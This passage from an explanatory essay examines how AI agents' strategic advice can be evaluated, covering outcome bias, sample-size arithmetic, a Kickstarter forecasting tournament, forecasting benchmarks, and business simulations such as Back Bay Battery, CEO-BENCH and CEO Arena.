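A late grade can still be correct, but the delay matters more for agents than for people because companies replace models so often. If the shop learns in 2031 that an agent gave good advice in 2026, probably nobody will still be using that agent, whereas a human adviser's old record is still some evidence about the same person.

Evaluators can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about past decisions, such as whether a company should have entered a market in 2019. But a model may have read how the decision turned out. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, questions claims that models match the best human forecasters on questions that had already been resolved, partly because many of the studies report such leaks. Some developers give their forecasting systems only documents from before the event, but the underlying model may still have learned the outcome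 in training.

It is safer to ask about events in the near future. An adviser who recommends leaving the site's current host presumably expects the move to take less than, say, two months and downtime to stay below five hours in the first year. The directors can check both predictions within about a year. Both could be correct and the advice still bad, for example if the new host doubles its prices in the third year, so early results only partly measure the quality of the advice.

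### Forty years of decisions

Suppose an adviser picks the better of two options 60% of the time, and an evaluator wants to distinguish this from guessing. The usual standard is a 5% risk of seeing skill (or its opposite) in a guesser and an 80% chance of detecting real skill. The number of decisions needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 195$$

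The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance, and the square roots measure how much a single right-or-wrong result varies for a guesser and for the skilled adviser. At five big decisions a year, 195 decisions take about 39 years. The number falls quickly as skill rises:

| True hit rate | Decisions needed | Years at five a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | 157 |
| 60% | about 195 | 39 |
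| 70% | about 47 | 9 |
| 80% | about 20 | 4 |

Even these figures apply only if the decisions are independent. A shop's decisions depend on the same economy and engineers, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If $r$ is the correlation between the results of any two decisions, $n$ decisions carry as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 195 decisions are equivalent to about 10 independent ones.

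This is a strong reason to distrust a director's record, but a weaker one to give up on evaluating agents. No director can make 195 strategic decisions in a week, but an agent can advise on 195 companies in an afternoon. The evaluator then needs 195 comparable cases with known results, which can come from different companies. Such cases may well exist for choosing a host, but not for a merger between the only two firms in an industry.

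### Outcome bias

With so few cases, directors usually judge advice one result at a time, and people do this badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the odds in both versions and had been told to rate the thinking behind the decision.

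Across all matched cases, a good outcome raised ratings by 0.70 on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of 140 comparisons and lower in 9.3%. In the rest, they rated both the same, sometimes because they remembered their earlier answer. The sample was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes influenced ratings.

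The result of the rejected option can also distort how people judge a decision. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with monetary gambles, people rated the thinking behind a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. If the shop's old host went bankrupt a month after the move, the directors would probably think better of the adviser who told them to leave, even if nobody could have foreseen the bankruptcy.

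Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence. When the decision maker knew something the evaluator does not, a bad result suggests that the decision maker may have had reason to expect it. Outcomes also help in judging a series of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps show how many are red. A long record should therefore count for more than one good result, which is weak evidence by itself.

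A long record averages out luck, but it doesn't remove the effect of execution. An adviser who works mainly for well-run companies will have clients who do better, even if the advice is no better than anyone else's. An evaluator could assign advisers to companies at random, or score advisers' predictions about events that neither they nor their clients control.

A grader can also ignore the result and judge whether the decision made sense given what was known at the time. In the bypass case, the grader can weigh an 8% risk of death against five more years of life and relief from pain. Nobody has equivalent odds for the shop's choice of host, so graders would have to estimate them, and two graders with different views about hosting companies would give different grades.

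### The missing comparison, the rivals and the goal

A large retailer can test prices or delivery charges by varying them at random, but one shop cannot both leave its host and stay. If hundreds of similar shops agreed to choose at random whether to leave, a researcher could estimate the average effect of leaving. That estimate would be more useful to a typical shop than to one in an unusual situation.

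Strategic judgement is also hard to score by its outcomes because rivals can respond to a decision. Suppose an adviser observes that a competitor has charged £4 for delivery for years and recommends undercutting it. The shop cuts its charge to £2, and within a week the competitor does the same. The adviser was right about what the competitor had charged, but that was before the shop cut its own price.

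Skill can still be measured when opponents react. Poker players respond to each other's bets, and the better players still come out ahead over thousands of hands. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives poker and warfare as examples of environments that are uncertain but regular enough for good moves to improve the chance of success. The shop is harder to score because it makes only a few strategic decisions. Simulated companies can provide more, if the simulated rivals behave enough like real ones.

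More data won't settle the disagreement about goals. One director wants the lowest bill and another wants the most dependable site, so the same three years can be a failure to one and a success to the other. If they agreed on a target in advance, such as the lowest cost with under ten hours of downtime a year, an evaluator could score advice against it. But someone has to choose the target, and the score doesn't measure whether it was the right one.

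### When experience can be trusted

Directors who accept all six premises also have reason to doubt that they should rely on an experienced strategist instead of an agent, because people learn from outcomes too. If results are too late, too few and too mixed with luck to grade an adviser, they are also poor material for the adviser to learn from.

Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions that an expert's intuition has to meet before others should trust it:

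- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning that things an expert can observe have a stable relationship with what happens later.
- The expert has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

Firefighting meets both conditions. A building usually shows signs before it collapses, and a commander who misreads them finds out within minutes. Picking individual stocks fails the first condition, because if public information predicted a stock's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein also say that long-term political forecasting fails this condition, citing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

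Feedback can also give people false confidence in their judgement. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked by examining their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a manager who gives the best staff to the projects that look most promising may come to trust that judgement because the staff helped those projects succeed.

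Confidence does not help to identify good intuitions. People are often sure of a judgement because the information behind it is consistent, even when it is poor. People who succeed by chance also come to believe in their own skill. Expertise tends to be narrower than it appears. A financial analyst may be good at predicting whether a company will do well commercially but unable to tell whether its shares are cheap.

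When cues are weak but not useless, simple statistical formulas often do better than people, mainly because they use the cues the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Models could therefore plausibly beat people at business predictions based on many weak cues.

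### Thirty ventures with unknown results

In the preprint *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde tested this on Kickstarter, where people pledge money to proposed products. They chose 30 technology projects from the United States, each with a funding goal of at least \$10,000, and asked language models and people to predict which would raise the most money. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. The forecasters made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers deposited them in a public archive before the results were known. Most of the campaigns closed within three weeks, and the last closed on 29 November.

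This design prevents a model from remembering the answer, because no answer existed when it was trained. *WorldCup Arena* (2026), which used the same approach on all 104 matches of the football World Cup, points out that almost all published tests of models' forecasting still use past events. The Kickstarter design also gives results within weeks, and the researchers can see how every option turns out, because all 30 campaigns run whether or not a forecaster picks them.

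The forecasters read summaries of about 500 words that GPT-5 wrote from the projects' pages. The summaries covered the product, the team and the risks, but omitted names, the money raised so far and backers' comments. Each of 19 models compared every project with every other in both orders, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons per model. Projects were then ranked for each model by the number of comparisons they won.

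Csaszar and colleagues recruited managers online and kept 346 after excluding those who failed attention checks or appeared to have used AI. Each manager judged three pairs of projects, and their combined verdicts produced one ranking. Three investors each ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries while on camera. They were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme and had experience in fields such as venture capital and banking.

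The main score was Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the number of places between a project's predicted and actual rank, and $n$ is the number of projects, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 corresponds to a typical error of about 6 places, 0.45 to about 9, and 0.19 to about 11. A random ranking is typically wrong by about 12 places. ("Typical" here is the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight.)

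| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column is the money raised by a forecaster's top five projects divided by the money raised by the true top five. The preprint's introduction reports that the best human ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly, and the University of Michigan news article *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) repeats this as three in five. The figure in the detailed results is 67%, so the gap between the best model and the best human is smaller than the summaries imply.

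These results suggest that success in such a market is at least partly predictable. A model that ranks new products this well must be using some valid cues, even if nobody can identify them. Most of the larger GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on one model scoring well by chance. In a second set of 26 projects, which only models ranked, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored about 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.63.

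### How far the models were ahead

The evidence that models predict better than people is weaker than the evidence that models can predict at all. The best model's lead over the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. Its lead over the managers' ranking is much clearer (p = 0.001). The 870 comparisons provide less certainty than 870 independent ones would, because they all involve the same 30 projects. Luck is also more likely to have raised the top score among 19 models than the top score among 3 investors. Gemini's lower score on the second set is consistent with some luck on the first, although the second set was also harder to rank.

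The models and investors did slightly different tasks. Csaszar and colleagues had the models compare projects in pairs because they considered a direct ranking of all the projects "error-prone", but they asked the investors for a direct ranking. The managers did compare pairs, but their verdicts were combined into one ranking, so the study doesn't show how well a typical or very good manager predicts. The managers' consent form also said that their bonus for accuracy would depend on how closely their forecasts matched the crowd's, which may have encouraged some to guess the popular choice.

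Nobody in the study was known to be good at predicting Kickstarter campaigns. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the environment had valid cues, but the human forecasters probably lacked the practice and feedback needed to learn them. Someone who had followed hundreds of campaigns would be harder to beat.

The managers' ranking was close to chance overall, but the five projects it ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, far more than the best investor's top five. Projects raised between \$10 and \$481,926, and the two most successful raised 78% of the total for the five most successful, so any forecaster who put both in their top five would score at least 78%. An investor with money for five projects would prefer the managers' ranking to the best investor's, while someone who has to compare all 30 would prefer the best investor's. The two could disagree about who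 forecast well even if they agreed that money raised is what matters. Because the money score depends so heavily on two projects, it is also weak evidence of skill.

Averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's alone. The investor and the model did not discuss the projects, so this is little evidence of how well people and models work together.

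### What the tournament leaves out

Strategists generate options as well as rank them, but the 30 projects were supplied, and GPT-5 had already selected the information in the summaries. Sceptics about AI in strategy, such as the management scholars Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger, argue that the best strategies come from new theories about what could work, where there is little data to learn from. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results don't refute this, because Kickstarter may not require much theorising of this kind.

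The researchers also chose money pledged as the goal. It is only a rough measure of a venture's success, since a company can raise \$400,000 and never deliver the product. A foundation might prefer the project that helps the most people, but choosing it earns no credit in the tournament.

The forecasters also did not have to act on their predictions. A company that buys a start-up has to keep its engineers and combine the two businesses, so predicting whether the purchase will succeed partly means predicting how well the buyer will do this. Rivals may also respond to the purchase, whereas the Kickstarter campaigns did not change their plans in response to the models' rankings. Csaszar and colleagues list rivals' reactions, a firm's own execution and longer time horizons as the main gaps for later research. Csaszar told Smelser that they were not claiming strategy had reached its "chess moment",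 a reference to the computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### AI forecasts of real events

Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of events than Kickstarter does. Forecasters give probabilities, and the most common score is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. Over many questions, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score extracts more information from each case than a count of right and wrong answers does.

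Models have improved quickly at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat a selection of bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one lead was not statistically significant. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI system won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One question in the Cup was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the development of data centres.

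The other main evidence is ForecastBench, which compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others are generated automatically from data such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

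"Parity" here means that the scores are statistically indistinguishable, which doesn't show that they are equal. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the benchmark must estimate how those people would do on today's questions. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it added that only a fraction of the questions had been resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The company has an obvious interest in the dispute, but both points matter for strategy, where horizons are long.

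The market questions raise another doubt, because forecasters see the current market price and can copy it. In the forum post *The copier line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) calculated that no forecaster on ForecastBench, including the human superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price it was given. If the calculation is right, good scores on these questions are weak evidence that a forecaster can predict well without a market price, and no market exists for the shop's choice of host.

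Tournament wins also need to be interpreted with some caution. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares them to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned \$35 into \$1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, the sixth-best return in that market's history. When many people gamble on a market, some will make spectacular returns by luck, so this record is less informative than the tournament results.

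Together, the results make it likely that the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions about public events, but the systems seem less dependable where the past is a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, perhaps because they start from historical rates of change. These underestimates may be one large mistake repeated across related questions, but a company entering a new kind of market could make the same mistake.

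### Which premises survive

Late results and a small number of cases make some strategic judgements hard to score by their outcomes, but not all. A fund that screens hundreds of ventures a year can score its forecasters within months and average out much of the luck. A company making a decision that comes up once a decade still faces both problems.

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of the missing comparison by asking about events that the forecaster doesn't influence, so the problem remains in most cases of strategic judgement. The directors need to know how much downtime to expect if the shop leaves its host and how much if it stays, but only the forecast for the option they choose can ever be scored. According to an Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, and AI systems did significantly worse on them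 than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement and still rated AI below top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the directors' question. If well-run shops are more likely to leave their hosts, shops that leave will have less downtime even if leaving doesn't help. To study whether AI can separate cause from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. This shows the decision's effect exactly, but only within the game, and an agent that predicts Freeciv well may still be wrong about hosting companies.

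Execution and rivals' reactions also remain serious problems whenever the adviser's client has to carry out the decision in a real market. Trials across many companies could measure their average effect, but hardly any company will choose its strategy at random.

Better forecasting affects every premise except the disagreement about goals. Both directors can accept a forecast that leaving would save the shop eight hours of downtime a year and cost it £6,000, and still vote differently.

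## Expert agreement and business simulations as tests of strategy

It can take years to see how the online shop's choice of host turns out. To get results sooner, an evaluator can ask experts about the same options and measure how closely an agent's advice agrees with theirs, or let the agent run a simulated company and count what it earns. Agreement shows whether the agent judges strategies as experts do, while a simulation shows how well it performs under rules that somebody wrote. Neither directly measures whether its advice would help a real company.

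### Agreement with investors and strategists

The early evidence on agreement comes from models that are now several generations old. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim in which evaluators rated business plans edited by GPT-3.5 slightly above the human versions, by 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen plan edited by GPT-3.5 would be rated above a randomly chosen human version about 54% of the time. GPT-3.5 also rated start-ups' strategies, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with expert judges' scores. On the same assumption, the model and the judges would put two strategies in the same order about two times in three.

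Doshi and colleagues (2025) had a group of language models compare 60 generated business models in pairs. A second experiment used 60 real plans from a start-up competition at an American university. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many language models, roles and prompts came close to those of human strategy experts.

As with model judges in general, combining evaluations cancels out independent errors but not a preference that every grader shares. Suppose a grader's rating $x$ of a plan is the sum of the plan's quality $q$, a shared preference $b$, such as a liking for confident prose, and the grader's own error $e$:

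$$x = q + b + e$$

Let $q$ and $b$ be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let one model's error have a variance of 4. If there are enough experts for their errors to cancel out, their average rating is $q + b$. A single model's ratings then have a correlation of 0.58 with the experts' average and 0.41 with quality. Averaging the ratings of 20 such models raises the correlation with the experts to 0.95, but the correlation with quality only to 0.67. Adding more models cannot raise the correlation with quality above 0.71, because averaging does not reduce $b$.

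Good writing is a plausible candidate for $b$. Allen and McDonald describe a 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group that included a business case GPT-4 could not handle well. Consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, yet graders gave their recommendations higher scores for quality. The researchers could detect this mismatch between ratings and correctness because the case had a correct answer, but nobody could detect one in the shop's choice of host.

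The same problem affects the 2024 result. In the written debate *Can AI Do Strategy?* by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), Csaszar says the evaluators were experienced investors and the human plans came from entrepreneurs who had applied to a leading start-up accelerator. He describes the model's plans as generated, whereas Allen and McDonald describe them as edited. An editor can improve a plan's prose without changing its strategy, so the investors' preference is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 was a good strategist.

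In the same debate, Teppo Felin objects to averaging experts' opinions at all. He cites a 2025 study by Gius in which disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. Suppose three experts rate one plan 6, 6 and 6 and another 1, 8 and 9. Both plans average 6, but Gius's finding implies that the second is more likely to succeed. A model that perfectly reproduced the average would miss this difference. However, a program can calculate the spread of ratings as easily as their average. If disagreement does predict success, evaluators should record it, and a model could learn to use it.

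Share prices are a quicker measure of agreement than an expert panel, because they react to an acquisition within days and nobody has to recruit experts. The introductory essay to the journal issue that contains the debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, reports that machine-learning models can outperform human decision makers at predicting how the stock market will react to acquisitions. But the reaction reflects what investors expect, and they may all be wrong about whether the two companies will work well together.

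### Eight years in the battery business

Back Bay Battery is a teaching exercise in which business students run a fictional battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established technology and the rest from a new one, the supercapacitor. Each year the manager sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competition pushes down prices for the old batteries. Supercapacitors need several years of steady research before many customers want them, but then sales can grow very quickly. A manager who misses sales forecasts too badly, or loses money three years in a row, is fired, ending the run.

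Allen and McDonald gave the exercise to 34 models. A program sent each model the year's reports and entered its 14 decisions. They compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 students from a leading American MBA programme, collected between 2018 and 2025.

The project's page, *BBB Benchmark*, gives the composite score as an equally weighted average of total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year. If $x_k$ is a run's result on measure $k$, then

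$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{x_k - \min_k}{\max_k - \min_k}$$

where the minimum and maximum are the worst and best results of any run. A score is therefore meaningful only alongside the other runs in the same set.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the average student. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the student average. Later and generally stronger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, fell below the student average, even though newer models had kept improving on other tests, such as graduate-level science questions. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so the decline may not have continued.

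The later models made good profits but spent little on supercapacitors. In one run GPT-5 decided to pause all research on the new technology because of its "long lead times". These models were also fired earlier, but that explains only part of their low revenue, because models such as GPT-5 and o3 also made high profits and sold few supercapacitors in an easier version where nobody can be fired. Telling them to focus on the new technology helped slightly, but it made o3-mini perform much worse, because o3-mini then neglected the old batteries, lost money and was fired.

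Allen and McDonald conclude that the newer models are biased towards exploiting the existing business. That fits the models' explanations, but the ranking also depends on how profit, total revenue and new-technology revenue are weighted. Suppose one model scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 on these measures, while another scores 0.6 on all three. With equal weights the second wins, 0.60 to 0.43, but the first wins if profit counts for more than about 57% of the score and the other two measures share the rest equally. Neither the students nor the models were told which result to maximise. Total revenue and new-technology revenue also tend to rise together (a correlation of 0.56 among students and 0.76 among models), so equal weights favour growth more than they seem to.

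The students also had an advantage because they were taking a course that covered how new technologies displace old ones, which is the lesson the exercise teaches. A manager who underfunds supercapacitors does badly because the designers made supercapacitors succeed. The same caution would look wise in a market where the new technology never matured. The simulation follows fixed rules, so hundreds of runs show clearly how models behave in this one market but very little about how they would behave in others.

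The models' training data may also have included material about the exercise. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched published teaching materials. For the test they therefore renamed the company, its technologies and its customers, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six could give useful information about a simulation with the new name. This check is limited because the name was invented, and a model might still identify the exercise from the full briefing. But that would presumably have helped the newer models, so it doesn't easily explain why they did worse.

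### A start-up that lasts 500 days

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) built a longer and more detailed simulation. An agent starts a software company with \$1 million and no customers, and runs it for 500 simulated days. It has 34 tools for work such as setting prices, buying advertising and negotiating with large customers, along with a database of 19 tables. Customers fall into 26 groups, some of which the agent discovers only by paying for market research. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales. The final score is the cash left on day 500, and a company whose cash falls below zero is bankrupt.

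Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows a selection.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | \$12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | \$11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | \$2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | \$0.37 million | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | \$0.08 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | \$0.03 million | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | bankrupt | 3 |
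| Grok 4.20 | bankrupt | 3 |
| Rule-based policy | \$15.76 million | not given |

Only the first three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Their best-run figures overstate their typical performance, as pass@k does for an agent that gets only one attempt. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about \$3.8 million over its three runs, and Claude Fable 5, with one bankruptcy, averaged between \$4.2 million and \$8.4 million. All three runs used the same random seed, so they show little about how an agent would perform if the market's random events were different.

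The rule-based policy, which does not use a language model, beat every agent. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use. However, Chen and colleagues chose its settings by searching through many versions and keeping the best, while each agent had to learn the market as it went. A simple policy could therefore have earned more than any agent did, but the result does not show that anyone could have picked that policy on the first day. Chen and colleagues also estimate a loose upper limit of \$2.2 billion. None of these comparisons shows how a human manager would do.

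The weaker agents misread the market. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 put less than 20% of their advertising money into the channel that works best for each customer group, which is less than they would have put there by choosing channels at random. They also made much larger errors than the leading Claude models when predicting their cash four weeks ahead. GPT-5.5 had \$6.58 million partway through its best run but finished with about \$33,000. Claude Opus 4.7 switched early to cutting costs and waiting.

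Some of the strongest runs ended with plenty of cash but no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had none left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8's lost all of its customers around the middle of the simulation. Claude Fable 5 kept some until the last week. Because the score counts only cash, an agent isn't penalized for running the company down before day 500, whereas a real owner would normally care what the company could earn afterward.

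The software around the model also affected performance. Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, than in the simple harness Chen and colleagues wrote. Each model took far fewer steps per simulated day in its coding tool.

### When the rivals are agents too

The competitor in this simulation is a formula. It raises customers' expectations on a preset schedule and also whenever the agent improves quality, by 20% to 50% of the gain. Real rivals can do things that no formula covers. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real competition by putting eight companies in one market, each run by an agent. Every seven simulated days, the agents set prices, order stock and divide their budgets without seeing one another's records. This simulation also lasts 500 days.

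Yan and colleagues tested eight models and a fixed rule in 27 markets, with 24 results for each model and for the rule. The score is a company's final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the company's starting value.

| Chief executive | Mean score | Bankruptcy rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +\$116,940 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +\$98,440 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +\$8,040 | 0% |
| Fixed rule | −\$47,300 | 0% |
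| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −\$114,500 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −\$119,790 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −\$159,330 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −\$314,360 | 12.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −\$434,880 | 37.5% |

Most agents lost money on average, and 145 of the 216 companies ended below their starting value. The successful agents seem to have matched their spending to demand. Astra repeatedly cut surplus stock and unused capacity, while Sol spent heavily on marketing and then shrank the company as demand weakened. Qwen's small profit is less certain because its average result in one market switched between profit and loss across repeated runs.

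An agent in a shared market can gain by serving customers better or by taking business from the others. To distinguish the two, Yan and colleagues replaced one agent with the fixed rule and reran the market with everyone else in place. Sol's company earned about \$132,000 more than the rule did, but its presence cost the other seven companies a total of about \$221,000. Astra's company earned about \$116,000 more than the rule, and its rivals earned a total of about \$350,000 more than they did against the rule. Astra's rivals lost revenue but cut their spending by more, while Sol's rivals didn't save enough to cover their lost revenue.

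Astra has the higher mean score, but Sol gained more over the rule. A shareholder would care mainly about the company's own profit, while a regulator might care more about the whole market, so even here, which agent is the better strategist depends on whose interests matter. The effects on rivals are also uncertain because they come from only three versions of the market. Only four of the 56 effects of one agent on another were larger than their variation between runs.

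### Grading the plan instead of the profit

A different benchmark, from *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), is also called CEO-Bench, so a "CEO-Bench score" can refer to unrelated tests. In this one, a model has to move capital between a company's divisions using conflicting recommendations from four advisers. For example, the finance chief may want to save cash while the marketing chief sees an opportunity that will soon close. A single model works through all four views and decides in one pass, so no adviser can argue back.

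This benchmark grades the plan itself. Many of its 13 scenarios allow several kinds of plan, such as rapid growth or a gradual shift, each with its own permitted range of transfers. A program checks whether the plan obeys the company's constraints, reflects the conflicting advice, takes account of earlier decisions and moves a suitable amount of money. The designers still decide which plans are acceptable, so the program in effect measures agreement with them.

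Five models, all small or old by current standards, scored between 63.9 and 73.9 out of 100 overall. They did best at producing valid plans (79 to 93) and worst at judging how bold to be (58 to 70). Dai and colleagues also found that models sometimes followed one adviser and ignored the rest, or chose caution whenever the evidence was unclear.

Oddly, Qwen-Plus averaged about 60 on the easy scenarios and 87 on the "adversarial" ones, which are meant to contain the strongest conflicts. Nemotron-9B showed almost the same pattern. Dai and colleagues suggest that extreme conflicts may give clearer signals. But the 13 scenarios are divided among four difficulty levels, so each level has only about three, and each model attempted each scenario once. Chance could therefore explain much of the pattern. The scoring rules may also happen to favor the way those models respond to the harder cases.

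### What the designers settle in advance

Simulations avoid several of the obstacles to scoring real strategy. Results arrive quickly, and an evaluator can run as many companies as the budget allows and replay the same market with one decision changed. This is possible because the designers fix what each action leads to and what counts as success. A program can then calculate the score, which makes the task machine-checkable, but the designers have already answered some of the strategic questions before the agent starts.

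Suppose an engineer builds a simulator for the online shop, and everyone accepts the forecast that leaving the host would save eight hours of downtime a year and cost £6,000 a year. Leaving is worthwhile if an hour of downtime costs the shop more than £750. If the engineer sets that hourly cost at £500, agents score well by staying, and if the engineer sets it at £1,000, they score well by leaving. The simulator can grade hundreds of agents with perfect consistency, but the choice it rewards depends on the engineer's estimate of how much a dependable site is worth, which is what the directors were disagreeing about.

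The designers also decide which actions an agent can take. An agent in Chen and colleagues' simulation can change prices or start a research project, but it can't sell the company, merge with a rival or decide to make something else. Some of the best real strategies may be ones the simulation leaves out.

These simulations are still worth using, because an agent that runs out of money, or never works out which customers are profitable, would probably fail in a real company too. Good results are harder to interpret, because the studies do not show that agents or people who do well in these simulations also make better decisions outside them. Rankings also vary between simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro appear in both Chen and colleagues' benchmark and CEO Arena. Sol came first of the three in both, but Sonnet 5 beat DeepSeek in one and lost to it in the other. Three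 models are too few for a firm conclusion, but ranking the same agents in many simulations would show how much a score depends on the particular market.

### Can strategy be made more verifiable?

Csaszar argues that AI can do strategy if researchers make it verifiable. Chess programs improved because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but strategy has no comparable signal. He proposes three kinds of test: standard prediction tasks on cases the system has not seen, such as how a product launch will turn out; comparisons in which experts rate AI-generated plans against human ones; and tests of abilities desirable in a chief executive, such as reasoning about causes. His later Kickstarter tournament is a test of the first kind. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School wants open tournaments in which people, people with AI and eventually AI agents alone tackle the same strategic challenges.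 He adds that the fair comparison is with human strategists, who also work from incomplete information and make mistakes.

Others in the debate doubt that such tests measure the hardest part of strategy. Mari Sako of Oxford argues that strategy begins with deciding what the problem is, while an exam supplies the problem. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman thinks models could learn from past results to predict whether fairly routine decisions, such as marketing campaigns, will succeed. For larger decisions that depend on innovation, she says it is unclear what would count as a correct answer for training. Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy at all, because it recombines patterns from the past while strategists form theories about things that don't yet exist.

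Felin's argument is about what AI can do, while Hullman's and much of Sako's are about what anyone can score. Even if Felin is wrong about AI, there might be no way to grade its best ideas. The issue's introductory essay, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, similarly separates the depth of reasoning a strategic task needs from the conditions under which a company would hand the task to AI. Those conditions include being able to score decisions repeatedly, limit the damage from mistakes, define a good result and hold someone responsible. The essay predicts that AI will enter strategy where performance is easiest to measure, which may not be where it is most useful.

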